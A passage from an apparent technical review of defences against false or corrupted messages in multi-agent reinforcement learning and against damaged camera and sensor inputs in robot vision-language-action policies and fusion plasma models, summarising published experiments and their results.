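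Suppose that each message is a single number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that two neighbours' numbers have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own number is 1.0. Before reading the message, the receiver gives it a weight of 0.9, meaning a 90 percent chance that it is truthful and a 10 percent chance that it is a plausible lie. If the sender reports 0.8, the weight rises to 0.97. If the sender reports −1.0, the weight falls to 0.003, although −1.0 is a normal value by itself. If the agents were so far apart that their numbers had no correlation, the weight would stay at 0.9 for either report.

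In the first test, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing would be right half the time. Mitchell and colleagues compared their weights with a limit on the size of the numbers in a message, and with a version that evaluates each message separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one corrupted sender of each class (a dash marks a combination without a separate result).

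| Corrupted sender | No weights | Size limit | Each message alone | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Faulty | 74.2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Naive | 50.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Cautious | 54.9 | 56.3 | – | 73.5 |
| Omniscient | – | – | 54.0 | 63.5 |

Simple checks were enough against a naive attacker, who did not try to look normal. The comparison between neighbours was essential against a cautious attacker, who kept each message within the normal range. The omniscient attacker roughly halved the team's advantage over guessing.

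The receiver also has to assume a maximum number of corrupted senders. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 57.8 percent when the receivers allowed for one and 74.8 percent when they allowed for two. Allowing for three when there was only one attacker lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so it is safer to set the maximum too high than too low.

In the second test, six robots had to cover a maze-like area as quickly as possible. One was selfish and used its messages to keep more of the area for itself. The table shows the percentage of the area the team had covered by step 58, when six perfectly coordinated robots would have finished.

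| Selfish robot | No weights | Gaussian-process weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Naive | 44.5 | 64.9 |
| Omniscient | 52.6 | 56.5 |

Six honest robots that did not communicate covered 45.9 percent, so communication with the weights on was still worthwhile even when one robot was omniscient. The omniscient robot did less damage than the naive one even with the weights off, probably because it had learned to send milder false messages that would get past the weights.

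Mitchell and colleagues also tried taking the median of the neighbours' messages, which ignores extreme values. With six honest robots, coverage fell to 50.9 percent, only slightly higher than with no communication. If only one of five neighbours reports an unexplored corridor, the median leaves that report out. But the policy had learned to use sums of messages, so part of the loss may come from giving it medians without retraining.

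### Detecting and repairing false messages

The message filter of Xue and colleagues tries to recover what a corrupted sender would have said. In their experiments, the attacker takes over one agent and sends

m′ = (1 − ω)·m + ω·δ,

where m is the agent's original message, δ comes from a network trained to lower the team's reward, and ω sets the proportions. In another version, the attacker simply adds δ to m. The attacker also pays a penalty for straying far from the original message, which makes its messages harder to notice.

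The filter has two parts, a detector and a reconstructor. The detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and the filter uses this probability to decide at random whether to repair the message. The detector learns from the team's reward and from labels that show which messages were false. The reconstructor receives only the suspect message and learns to output the original. It also trains on honest messages, which it should leave unchanged, so a false alarm should do little harm. This training requires the original and corrupted versions of every attacked message, which are easy to record in a simulator.

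Xue and colleagues tested the filter with three existing communication methods. One of them, TarMAC, controlled simulated cars that had to cross junctions without colliding.

| Traffic task | Success, no attack | Attacked | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (one junction) | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Hard (four junctions) | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

The filter recovered almost three-quarters of the loss in both tasks. But in the hard task, the results with and without the filter were uncertain by 7 to 8 points either way, so the 4.5-point gain could be due to chance.

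Another experiment used CommNet in a task where three predators had to cooperate to catch prey. Random noise in the messages did little harm, but the trained attacker lowered the team's return by 40 percent in one version of the task and by 33 percent in the other, which penalized failed attempts to catch prey. The filter restored the return to near its original level. It also worked in StarCraft II battles with two attackers among four agents, although it took much longer to train.

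Xue and colleagues then disabled each part of the filter in turn. When they replaced the reconstructor's output with a random message, the team hardly recovered. The defence also worked poorly when they removed the detector and repaired the message of a randomly chosen agent. These tests show that detection matters and that a repaired message is better than a random one. But a random message is itself corrupted, so the tests do not show whether repairing a suspect message is better than dropping it.

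The repair also depends on the attacker keeping to the pattern the reconstructor has learned. Suppose ω is 0.3 and the attacker always uses δ = −1. An original message of 0.5 then arrives as 0.05, and a reconstructor that has learned this pattern can recover it by calculating (0.05 + 0.3)/0.7 = 0.5. If the attacker switches to δ = +1, the message arrives as 0.65 and the same calculation gives 1.36, which is much further from the original than the corrupted message was.

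A test with CommNet showed a similar weakness. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker retrain against it, the team's return fell by about 30 percent in the version without the penalty and about 20 percent in the version with it.

Their answer is R-MACRL, which trains many attackers and filters against each other:

1. Measure how well each filter does against each attacker.
2. Find a mixture of filters and a mixture of attackers such that neither side could do better by changing its own mixture (a Nash equilibrium).
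3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collection and repeat.

During deployment, the team draws its filter at random from the final mixture, so an attacker cannot tune its messages to a single target. Compared with using a single filter, this raised the expected return (or reduced the expected penalty) by 2 to 11 percent in all six tests with one attacker. These gains are small compared with how much the team lost when an attacker retrained.

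### Training with missing messages

Dropping a suspect message has the same effect as losing it in transmission, so research on unreliable channels gives some idea of how well dropping messages could work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tests policies under several levels of message loss. At the heaviest level, the agents are almost cut off from each other. The table shows average scores in a simulated chase.

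| Training | All messages arrive | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|
| With every message | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| With 20% of messages dropped at random | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Full method | 134.7 | 138.0 |

The full method also drops 20 percent of messages in training. It rewards agents when delivered messages influence their actions and penalises them when lost ones do, so the policy learns not to react to whatever replaces a lost message.

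Training with some message loss clearly prevented a collapse. However, the two robust policies scored almost the same whether they received every message or hardly any, which suggests that they had mostly learned to manage without messages. Their scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of 60 to 90. The baseline that supposedly used no communication scored 5.2 when all messages arrived and 71.2 under heavy loss, which is hard to explain because the state of the channel should not have affected it.

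The amount of message loss in training mattered more in another task. Under heavy loss, the score of a policy trained with 20 percent of messages dropped fell from −6.8 to −27.3, while that of a policy trained with 80 percent dropped stayed at about −6.7. The plasma policies with missing sensors showed a similar effect. Training with the same pattern of losses as in the test also helped, improving one score from −127.6 to −98.0.

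A message can also lose part of its content. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train agents to send messages that help predict their next observations, and then compress the messages lossily. The teams still performed well under heavy compression. Such losses are easier to handle than false messages because they are not designed to mislead the receiver.

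### Voting over subsets of messages

Training with missing messages is also the basis of a defence against false ones. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, propose the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which works as follows:

1. Train the policy without an attacker, giving it only k randomly chosen messages at each step.
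2. In use, form every possible subset of k messages from those received, and run the policy once on each subset.
3. If the actions come from a fixed list, choose the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a steering angle, take the median.

The policy also always has its own observations. AME does not need to identify the false messages, but its guarantee requires a limit on how many there are.

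For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be free of false messages. If M messages arrive and C of them are false, the condition is

choose(M − C, k) > ½ · choose(M, k),

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Suppose that a team has nine agents and two of them lie. An honest agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. The six honest messages form 15 of these pairs, just over half, so pairs meet the condition. The eight messages also form 56 triples, of which only 20 are clean, so triples fail. The table gives the percentage of clean subsets for eight messages.

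| Messages per subset | One false message | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 75% | 54% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 36% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 7% |

When most subsets are clean, the median action lies between the lowest and highest actions they give, so an attacker can shift the result only within that range. For example, if three clean subsets give speeds of 40, 45 and 50 and two contaminated ones both give 200, the median is 50.

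This range can include bad actions, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In the corridor example, suppose 8 of the 15 clean pairs lead the policy to pass an obstacle on the left and 7 on the right. If the attacker makes the other 13 pairs lead the policy to drive straight ahead, the median action is also straight ahead, and the robot hits the obstacle.

Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost, but it is very loose. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, if changing the action within the clean range alters the probabilities of the next states by a total of 0.01, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100.

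For actions from a fixed list, the condition is that the chosen action receives more votes than the pairs containing false messages could cast. With two false messages among eight, 13 of the 28 pairs contain a false message, so an action with 14 or more votes must have at least one from a clean pair. The policy could therefore have chosen that action without an attack. The receiver can check the condition by counting votes. If it holds at every step, the total reward is at least the lowest that the policy could have earned from randomly chosen clean subsets, which may be well below its average.

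Sun and colleagues tested AME with pairs of messages in Food Collector with nine agents and in a stock-management task with ten distributors. They trained attackers to lower one agent's reward as much as possible. With one or two false messages, AME earned about as much as with none. With three, where the guarantee no longer holds, it still did better than an undefended policy and a policy trained against attackers. Under strong attacks, those two policies sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate.

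Small subsets give each run of the policy less information. In Food Collector, larger subsets earned more reward without an attack but were more vulnerable to false messages. Sun and colleagues suggest removing the most suspicious messages first. With 30 agents and three false messages, the guarantee allows subsets of at most five messages. If a detector removes one false message, subsets of eight are allowed. But if it removes an honest message instead, only 35 percent of those larger subsets contain no false messages, and the guarantee fails.

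### Weighting messages by reliability

Another approach uses all the messages but gives the doubtful ones less influence. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, call their version ADMAC. It gives each possible action a score,

v = b(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ · f(o, mⱼ),

and then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The term b(h) contains the scores based on the agent's own observations so far. The function f converts the current observation o and message mⱼ into a score for each action, and the weight wⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the message's estimated reliability.

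Suppose an agent has no preference of its own between left and right. An honest message adds 2 to the score for left, and a false one adds 3 to the score for right. If both messages have a weight of 1, the agent goes left with a probability of 27 percent. If the honest message has a weight of 0.9 and the false one 0.1, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the probability rises to 82 percent.

Summing separate scores for each message makes it easy to control each message's influence, but the policy cannot fully use messages that make sense only in combination. For example, a sum of separate scores cannot capture the effect of a message that indicates which of two others to believe. This limitation did not seem to matter in the experiments, because summing the scores did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

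The weights come from a network that Yu and colleagues train on labelled messages, some honest, some random and some designed to mislead the policy. To label a message, they find the action that the agent would most probably choose with no false messages. The message counts as reliable if it gives that action a score above the average for all actions. A false message that happens to support the right action therefore counts as reliable, and an honest one that supports a worse action does not. This is sensible for choosing actions, but the weight does not measure whether a message is true.

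Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC with five agents in Food Collector and two other tasks, using four attacks that the network had not seen in training. ADMAC performed better overall than undefended TarMAC, training against attackers, and AME. It did better still with a perfect reliability estimator, which was given the correct label of every message. The gap was smaller where the learned estimator classified messages more accurately, so the defence is limited by how well it estimates reliability.

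### Information that only the sender has

Yu and colleagues object that AME, by following the consensus, prevents agents from using information that only one sender has. In their tests, AME did poorly even without an attack, because most votes can be cast without the useful message. For example, if only one of eight teammates has seen the agent's food, that teammate's message appears in just 7 of the 28 pairs. The policy has to choose without it in the other 21, and those votes will usually decide the outcome.

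The objection is strongest in Treasure Hunt, one of Yu and colleagues' tasks. Each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it has to tell the other agents, who cannot see that treasure. Messages probably overlapped more in the tasks where AME did well. For instance, the ten distributors all report samples of the same customer demand, so ignoring a few of them loses little information. In Sun and colleagues' version of Food Collector, agents keep the latest message from each teammate, and several of these messages may point to the same food.

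The small teams also put AME at a disadvantage in the comparison. An agent in a team of five receives four messages. If one is false, only half of the six possible pairs of messages are clean, which is not enough for the guarantee with continuous actions. Under Sun and colleagues' rule for choosing the subset size, the policy would therefore receive only one message at a time. Yu and colleagues do not report the size they used. Their attacks also corrupted each message independently. If each message has a 30 percent chance of being false, at least two of the four are false 35 percent of the time, and AME's guarantee does not cover that case. These attacks make the results under attack a weaker test of AME, but they cannot explain its poor results without an attack.

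They also object to reconstruction. Useful messages contain something the receiver does not know, so if an attacker replaces one completely, the receiver cannot recover the original. This agrees with the earlier argument that a reconstruction adds no information. If ω equals 1 in Xue and colleagues' formula and δ does not depend on m, the false message contains no trace of the original, so the reconstructor could only produce a typical message.

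Xue and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because their attackers mixed the false message with the original or added to the original, and were penalized for large changes. The reconstructor therefore usually had some of the original to work from. These experiments show that a filter can repair distorted messages, but not that it can recover replaced ones. Yu and colleagues did not test R-MACRL, so their objection rests on the argument alone. A reconstructor could in principle fill the gap using messages from other teammates who had seen the same thing, but Xue and colleagues' version repairs each message separately.

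Lost information is a problem for ADMAC too, since giving a false message less weight does not reveal what the sender actually saw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain unique information, because their reliability is then hard to judge. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing can tell that a message about food there is false, but it cannot judge such a message about a place it has never visited.

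No defence based only on the content of messages can stop an agent from ever following a false report, for the same reason that an estimator can correct only a limited number of corrupted sensors. If no other agent knows whether there is food to the north, a false report of it can look exactly like a true one, so an agent that follows the true report would also follow the false one.

If a sender is too far away for its observations to correlate with any other agent's, its Gaussian-process weight stays at the prior probability that it is honest. The receiver keeps most of the useful information but can still be misled by plausible lies.

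As in the earlier rule for rejecting readings, whether the agent should act on such a message depends on how much it would gain if the message is true and lose if it is false. If a true report of food would save 30 steps and a false one would waste 10, the agent should follow it whenever the chance that it is true is above 25 percent. The agent should be far more certain before acting on a message that a junction is clear, because in the traffic task the penalty for a collision is 10 points, while the penalty for waiting another step is usually only a fraction of a point.

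### Choosing which message to attack

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, test an attacker that alters the messages with the most influence on the receiver's choice of action. The attacker has full knowledge of the agents' networks and uses it to calculate how strongly a small change to each message would affect that choice. In almost all their tests, this attack did at least as much damage as choosing messages at random. Agents that shared their raw observations were much more vulnerable than agents that had learned to communicate with only four possible signals.

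Xue and colleagues chose the corrupted agent at random, and Yu and colleagues gave every message the same chance of being attacked. Standen and colleagues did not test any defences, but their results suggest that a more selective attacker might do more damage with the same number of false messages. AME's guarantees hold whichever messages the attacker chooses, as long as there are not too many.

Changing the format of messages can also make them more robust. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) encode each observation as a long list of numbers and spread every fact over many positions, so the message stays readable when noise alters some of them. They report better results in noisy conditions than several other methods, including some that they had combined with AME. But this encoding protects messages only in transit. If a corrupted agent encodes a false location,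 the receiver will decode that false location without error.

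## Experiments on robot policies and plant models with faulty sensors

Many robot arms now run vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cube in the bowl", and output movements. Most VLAs output several actions at once, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model receives another image.

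Retraining a vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a lot of compute, so most of the defences tested so far leave the model unchanged. They repair the images it receives, move the camera, or briefly take control of the robot's arm.

### Repairing every image

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues placed a repair network between the camera and the VLA model (*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, 2026). Their Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) receives every frame, damaged or not, and outputs a complete new image. It divides the frame into patches and learns how they relate to each other, so it can fill in a damaged patch using the rest of the image. It has no memory of earlier frames.

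To train it, they ran VLAs in two standard sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, LIBERO and Meta-World, without any corruption. They kept one successful run per task, cut it into frames and damaged copies of the frames. This gave 27,310 pairs of damaged and clean images for ten LIBERO tasks and 21,350 pairs for 50 Meta-World tasks. Each set of tasks had its own CRT, which learned to minimise

10 · (pixel error) + 1 · (structural error) + 0.05 · (adversarial loss).

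The pixel error is the absolute difference in pixel values between the repaired image and the clean one. The structural error measures how much the two differ in brightness, contrast and structure. For the adversarial loss, a second network learns to distinguish repaired images from real ones, and the CRT's loss increases when that network succeeds. The adversarial loss discourages blurry repairs, but it has a small weight because an image can look real and still have the wrong content.

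The tests used the same five kinds of damage as the training: a black square in the centre of the image, random noise, black horizontal lines covering 20 percent of the image, the same lines covering 50 percent, and water drops. The table shows success rates without and with the CRT for two VLAs, the large π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA.

| Image | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
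|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Lines, 50% | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Lines, 20% | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

For π0.5, the repair undid almost all the damage from lines, drops and the black square. The square covers the area where the arm usually works, so the CRT had to reconstruct objects hidden behind it. The CRT had trained on the same ten tasks, which must have made this much easier. Placing an object somewhere unexpected behind the square would be a harder test.

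Under random noise, the repair lowered π0.5's score from 87 to 79 percent, though the paper's text lists this change among the recoveries. Noise leaves some evidence of the true brightness in every pixel, and π0.5 could evidently use it, since noise alone lowered its score by only three points. The CRT may have smoothed away details that the policy needed.

SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 points on clean images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the slight differences between a repaired image and a real one. Constant repair is therefore worthwhile only if the camera fails often enough for the gain on damaged images to outweigh the loss on clean ones. The earlier rule for rejecting readings weights gains and losses by frequency in the same way.

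For π0.5, repair gains 85 points under heavy lines and loses 1 point when there is no fault, so it helps overall if more than about 1.2 percent of attempts have the fault. For SmolVLA on LIBERO, even in the best case, where repair gains 14 points under light lines, it helps overall only if more than 42 percent of attempts have the fault.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues therefore propose running the CRT only when a detector finds corruption. That would protect SmolVLA's performance on clean images. It would not help π0.5 on noisy images, because the detector would correctly detect the noise and trigger the CRT, which does more harm than the noise.

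### When the scene changes during a task

In those tests, the researchers compared separate sets of attempts with and without damage. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead ran each simulated attempt twice, with the same starting state and the same actions until the gripper first came close to a chosen object. One run then continued normally, while in the other something changed and stayed changed until the end. Any difference in the outcome must come from what happened after that moment.

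The benchmark has 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of eight events. The success rates of all fourteen policies tested fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points after an event. Of the attempts that would have succeeded without the event, 21 to 56 percent failed.

| Kind of change | Events | Loss across the fourteen policies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | target or its destination moves | 21.2 to 52.4 |
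| Observation | camera shifts, or sensor noise starts | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Appearance and clutter | new lighting, new visual theme, extra objects | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| Path | an obstacle appears | 1.8 to 8.3 |

Only the sensor-noise event damages the image. It cut the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, from 43.4 to 0.3 percent. After the other events, the camera shows the new scene correctly, but the robot may still be carrying out actions based on the old one.

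#### Queued actions

Zhang, Jin and colleagues use the term "stale-action exposure" for the number of queued actions a robot carries out between an event and its next image. Running a queue amounts to holding the last value, since the old image still determines what the robot does. Among the six policies with detailed records, the median exposure was two actions for π0.5, three or four for three others, and seven for Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM.

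If these actions caused most of the failures, requesting new images more often should help. A test on 800 pairs with four policies varied the number of actions between images. Success was at least 11 points lower with an event than without one at every setting. For π0.5, the loss was about 13 points whether a new image came after two, four or eight actions.

X-VLA, another policy, did better with fewer images. After an event, it succeeded in 10.8 percent of attempts with a new image every two actions and 39.2 percent with one every sixteen. Without an event, its success rate also rose, from 21.9 to 60.4 percent. However, the researchers changed the length of X-VLA's chunks along with the interval, so part of the improvement may come from planning longer movements.

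Another test moved the camera either before the attempt began or partway through it. Across three policies, the robot succeeded with the original view and with the new view from the start, but failed when the view changed midway, in 84 cases. In 13 of these, the robot carried out no actions after the change that had been planned before it, so stale actions cannot explain every failure. A policy also has to continue from the arm's current position, which may be one the arm would never have reached under the new view.

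### Repairing only bad images

LIBERO-MAX also directly compares no repair, constant repair and repair only when an image looks bad. The comparison used X-VLA in 300 cases where the images suddenly became noisy and black rectangles covered 8 or 16 percent of each image.

The repair needs no training. It fills in roughly rectangular areas that are almost completely black, using the surrounding pixels. It then applies a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to reduce noise while mostly preserving edges. The gate switches the repair on when the estimated noise reaches 12 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or when the suspected black areas cover at least 3.5 percent of the image. The gate receives only the current images, with no signal that an event has occurred.

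| Repair | Success without event | Success after event | Gain after event (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% | – |
| Constant | 68.3% | 47.3% | 6.7 points (2.3 to 11.0) |
| Gated | 67.0% | 47.7% | 7.0 points (3.0 to 11.3) |

Gated repair turned 33 failures into successes but also 12 successes into failures. It reduced the loss caused by the event by about a quarter, from 26.0 to 19.3 points. The repair can spread nearby colours into a black rectangle but cannot recover an object hidden there, which probably explains part of the remaining loss. The CRT recovered far more for π0.5, but the CRT had been trained on the same tasks and kinds of damage.

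The difference between gated and constant repair after an event was 0.3 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 4.0, so either could be better. This trial had little chance of showing a difference, because the gate switched on at every request for new actions after the noise began, so both versions repaired the images at the same times. Constant repair also did no visible harm when there was no event, and its filter changes a clean image only slightly. A gate matters more for a repair like the CRT, which redraws the whole image and lowered SmolVLA's success on clean images.

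With the gate, checking and repairing both camera images took an average of 48.8 milliseconds in runs with an event and 9.1 milliseconds in runs without one. X-VLA carries out 30 actions per request, so this delay occurs only once every 30 actions. A policy that requested a new image for every action would be delayed each time.

The trial did not test rejecting corrupted images. Because the noise never stopped, holding the last clean image would soon have left X-VLA with an outdated view. If the noise lasted only a few frames, holding that image might work as well as repairing the noisy ones, since X-VLA already takes 30 actions between images.

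### Estimating whether a repair would help

A gate that measures image quality cannot tell whether the damage matters for the task. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, estimate this directly. If r is the probability that the robot will fail, the benefit of removing corruption k is

Δₖ = r(all present corruptions) − r(all except k),

with the scene and instruction unchanged. If a robot would fail 90 percent of the time with fog and blur, and 40 percent of the time with blur alone, removing the fog is worth 0.5.

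Measuring Δₖ directly would mean running the robot many times with and without each corruption. Their model instead makes an estimate from a single image and the instruction:

1. A pretrained network turns the image and instruction into a list of numbers.
2. One part of the model uses these to describe the scene, and another describes the corruptions, with a separate block of numbers for each known type.
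3. A final network predicts the probability of failure from both descriptions.
4. The model sets one corruption's block to zero, predicts the failure probability again and takes the difference.

Training pushes each block towards zero whenever its corruption is absent, so that zero means there is no corruption of that type. It also removes signs of corruption from the scene description. Otherwise the final network could still use them, and setting the block to zero would have little effect.

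They collected 2,500 simulated attempts for each of two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, with six types of corruption, alone and combined, and trained the model on 60 percent of the attempts. They counted changed viewpoints, new tables and extra objects as corruptions too. For single corruptions, the estimates differed from the measured benefits by an average of 0.019 for π0.5 and 0.095 for OpenVLA. Three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how responsible each corruption was for a failure. Treated as estimates of the benefit, their ratings were off by 0.2 to 0.4. The stronger models recognised the corruptions well but could not tell which corruptions a particular policy tolerates.

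A table of average failure rates would also score well on this measure, because the measured benefits are differences between averages. But the model can distinguish between attempts with the same corruptions. Given one successful and one failed attempt with corrupted images, it assigned the higher risk to the failed one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the table. Its estimates also changed with fog density.

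Corruptions sometimes need to be corrected together. When OpenVLA faced both poor lighting and a changed viewpoint, the model estimated that correcting the lighting alone would reduce the risk of failure by 0.04, and correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19. Correcting both would reduce it by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. A safeguard that tried only one repair at a time would therefore miss most of the benefit.

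Sobolewski and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. They trained a separate model on part of a set of 150 attempts (25 for each condition).

| Corruption | Measured benefit of removal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With 25 attempts per condition, a measured benefit of 0.04 is one attempt, so the close agreement is partly luck. The ranking is clearer, since near-darkness almost always caused failure and the extra object hardly mattered.

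These estimates assume the corruption is removed perfectly, as when the lights are turned back on. A repair network leaves errors of its own, as the CRT did with noise, so the actual benefit may be smaller or even negative. The method also works only for types of corruption that were labelled in training, and it is not yet connected to an automatic repair.

### Moving the camera

If an obstacle hides an object, a repaired image can show only a guess about it. A robot that moves its camera can get a real observation. *ForkCast*, by Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), adds this option to an unchanged VLA. At each decision, it compares up to three possibilities:

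- **Carry on** with the VLA's planned actions.
- **Look again** from a better camera position, and use the actions that the VLA produces from there.
- **Replan** the arm's path towards the object's current position and grasp it.

A world model predicts what the robot's head camera would show 64 steps later under each option. A second network estimates from each prediction how far the task would have progressed, and the robot takes the option with the highest estimate. Carrying on is one of the options, so there is no separate detector or alarm threshold. Both networks learned from simulated runs in which the researchers returned to the same state and tried each option in turn.

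The method was tested with π0.5 on five simulated tasks. In some attempts, a thin pillar hid the target from the normal camera position, and in others the target slipped by 4 cm early on. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts per condition, including those for fixed strategies that use only one type of repair.

| Strategy | No disturbance | Target slips | Target hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
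| VLA alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Fixed schedule of looking again | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Fixed schedule of replanning | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Best option by simulated outcome | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Each fixed strategy helped with one disturbance but not the other. Replanning on a fixed schedule also lowered success when there was no disturbance, much as constant image repair did for SmolVLA. ForkCast succeeded in 18 of the 60 disturbed attempts, compared with 13 for scheduled replanning and 8 for the VLA alone. The five-attempt gap between ForkCast and scheduled replanning could easily be due to chance.

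In the last row, the robot tried every option in the simulator and took the one that made the most progress over 64 steps. It succeeded in only one more disturbed attempt than ForkCast. Better predictions over those 64 steps would therefore add little, and larger gains would need better repair actions or looking further ahead in the task.

ForkCast is slow. It took 1.4 seconds on average to choose among three options, not counting the time needed to move the camera. The robot has to try out camera positions before every decision, even if it then carries on as planned.

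Wen and colleagues tested ForkCast on a real two-armed robot after adapting its networks using 360 runs on that robot. The two tasks were moving a sponge and inserting a can, each with and without something blocking the view. ForkCast improved the success rate in all four settings, with 30 attempts per method in each. Turning the camera took less than a second, but raising it took about five. Delays this long may be acceptable with a sponge on a table, but the 0.5 m per second robot in the wall example would travel 70 cm during the calculation alone.

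### Continuing without images

Another option is to follow an existing plan until images return. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control*, Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a policy that plans almost the whole task at the start. Its long-horizon version, MGP-Long, represents the plan as a sequence of tokens, each standing for four actions. After every twelve actions, it uses the latest observation to recalculate each remaining token's probability, then replaces the least probable 70 percent.

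One test withheld observations at random on ten difficult Meta-World tasks. When an observation was missing, MGP-Long continued with its current plan, while DP3 and MGP-Short, which plan only a few actions ahead, held their position until the next one arrived. A fourth policy made a full plan from the first observation and never changed it.

| Policy | All observations | Some missing |
|---|---|---|
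| DP3 | 43.5% | 20.0% |
| MGP-Short | 48.9% | 20.5% |
| Full plan, never updated | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| MGP-Long | 56.3% | 52.5% |

The short-horizon policies lost more than half of their successes when they stopped. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the resulting motionless scenes, which look unlike anything in the training data. The pauses also use up time. MGP-Long lost less than four points, and raising the probability of missing observations from 35 to 70 percent made little further difference.

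The objects in these tasks stay still unless the robot moves them, so an old plan remains roughly valid. In five other tasks, a target, obstacle or basketball hoop moved during the attempt. A plan that was never updated succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 43.6 percent for MGP-Long and 43.0 percent for MGP-Short. No observations were missing in these five tasks, so it is unclear how well MGP-Long would perform when objects move and observations are missing. Moving the target was also among the most damaging events in LIBERO-MAX.

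Zhuang and colleagues also tested MGP-Long on a real robot arm that had to put a towel in one of two baskets. A light showed which basket to use, but only at the start. MGP-Long succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, and its success rate was the same when observations went missing during the movement. This task needs memory but little feedback, since a version of DP3 that planned everything from the first observation succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts.

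*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) describes a method that replays recorded demonstrations on a robot with two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the gripper. If one camera fails, the method finds demonstrations that match the other camera's image and the instruction, and combines their data to estimate a numerical summary of the missing image. It then uses the completed observation to choose a demonstration and repeats its actions without further feedback.

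With one camera missing throughout, this method succeeded in 44 to 73 percent of attempts on three sets of LIBERO tasks, compared with at most 30 percent for five other methods. But it needs images only at the start, while the others have to keep acting with a missing camera, so its advantage may come mostly from replaying a good demonstration. Searching with only the working camera and the instruction, without reconstruction, would help check this, but the reported tests did not include it.

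### Cheap substitutes in fusion data

The simplest way to fill a gap in an industrial plant's sensor data is with zero, an average or the last value. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) compares these substitutes using TokaMark, a benchmark built from recordings of the British fusion device MAST. The models use the previous 150 milliseconds of 18 signals to predict the electrical current in the plasma 100 milliseconds ahead. Because they don't control the plasma, the results are only indirect evidence about control.

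Gupta trained four models once each on 200 plasma runs without artificial gaps, then removed data from 50 test runs. When half of all values were missing at random, filling the gaps with zeros raised a recurrent network's error by 57 percent and a transformer's by 85 percent. Filling them with the last observed value hardly changed either model's error, because that value was always recent.

The ranking changed when the most recent data were missing. Replacing the last 10 percent of the window (15 milliseconds) with zeros more than tripled the recurrent network's error, while holding the last value raised it by only 1.7 percent. Holding the last value helped much less with longer gaps, because the network no longer had any recent information. When half the window was missing, filling it with the average value was worse than filling it with zeros, because a value typical of the whole data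 set can be very wrong for the present moment.

The average seemed to do better on a different measure. Gupta also used the predictions to warn of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes its magnetic confinement and can damage the machine. The alarm sounds when the predicted current falls far enough. The table shows how many of the 50 disruptions the recurrent network's alarm caught in advance.

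| Data | Disruptions caught |
|---|---|
| Complete | 26 of 50 |
| Last quarter missing, filled with zero | 0 of 50 |
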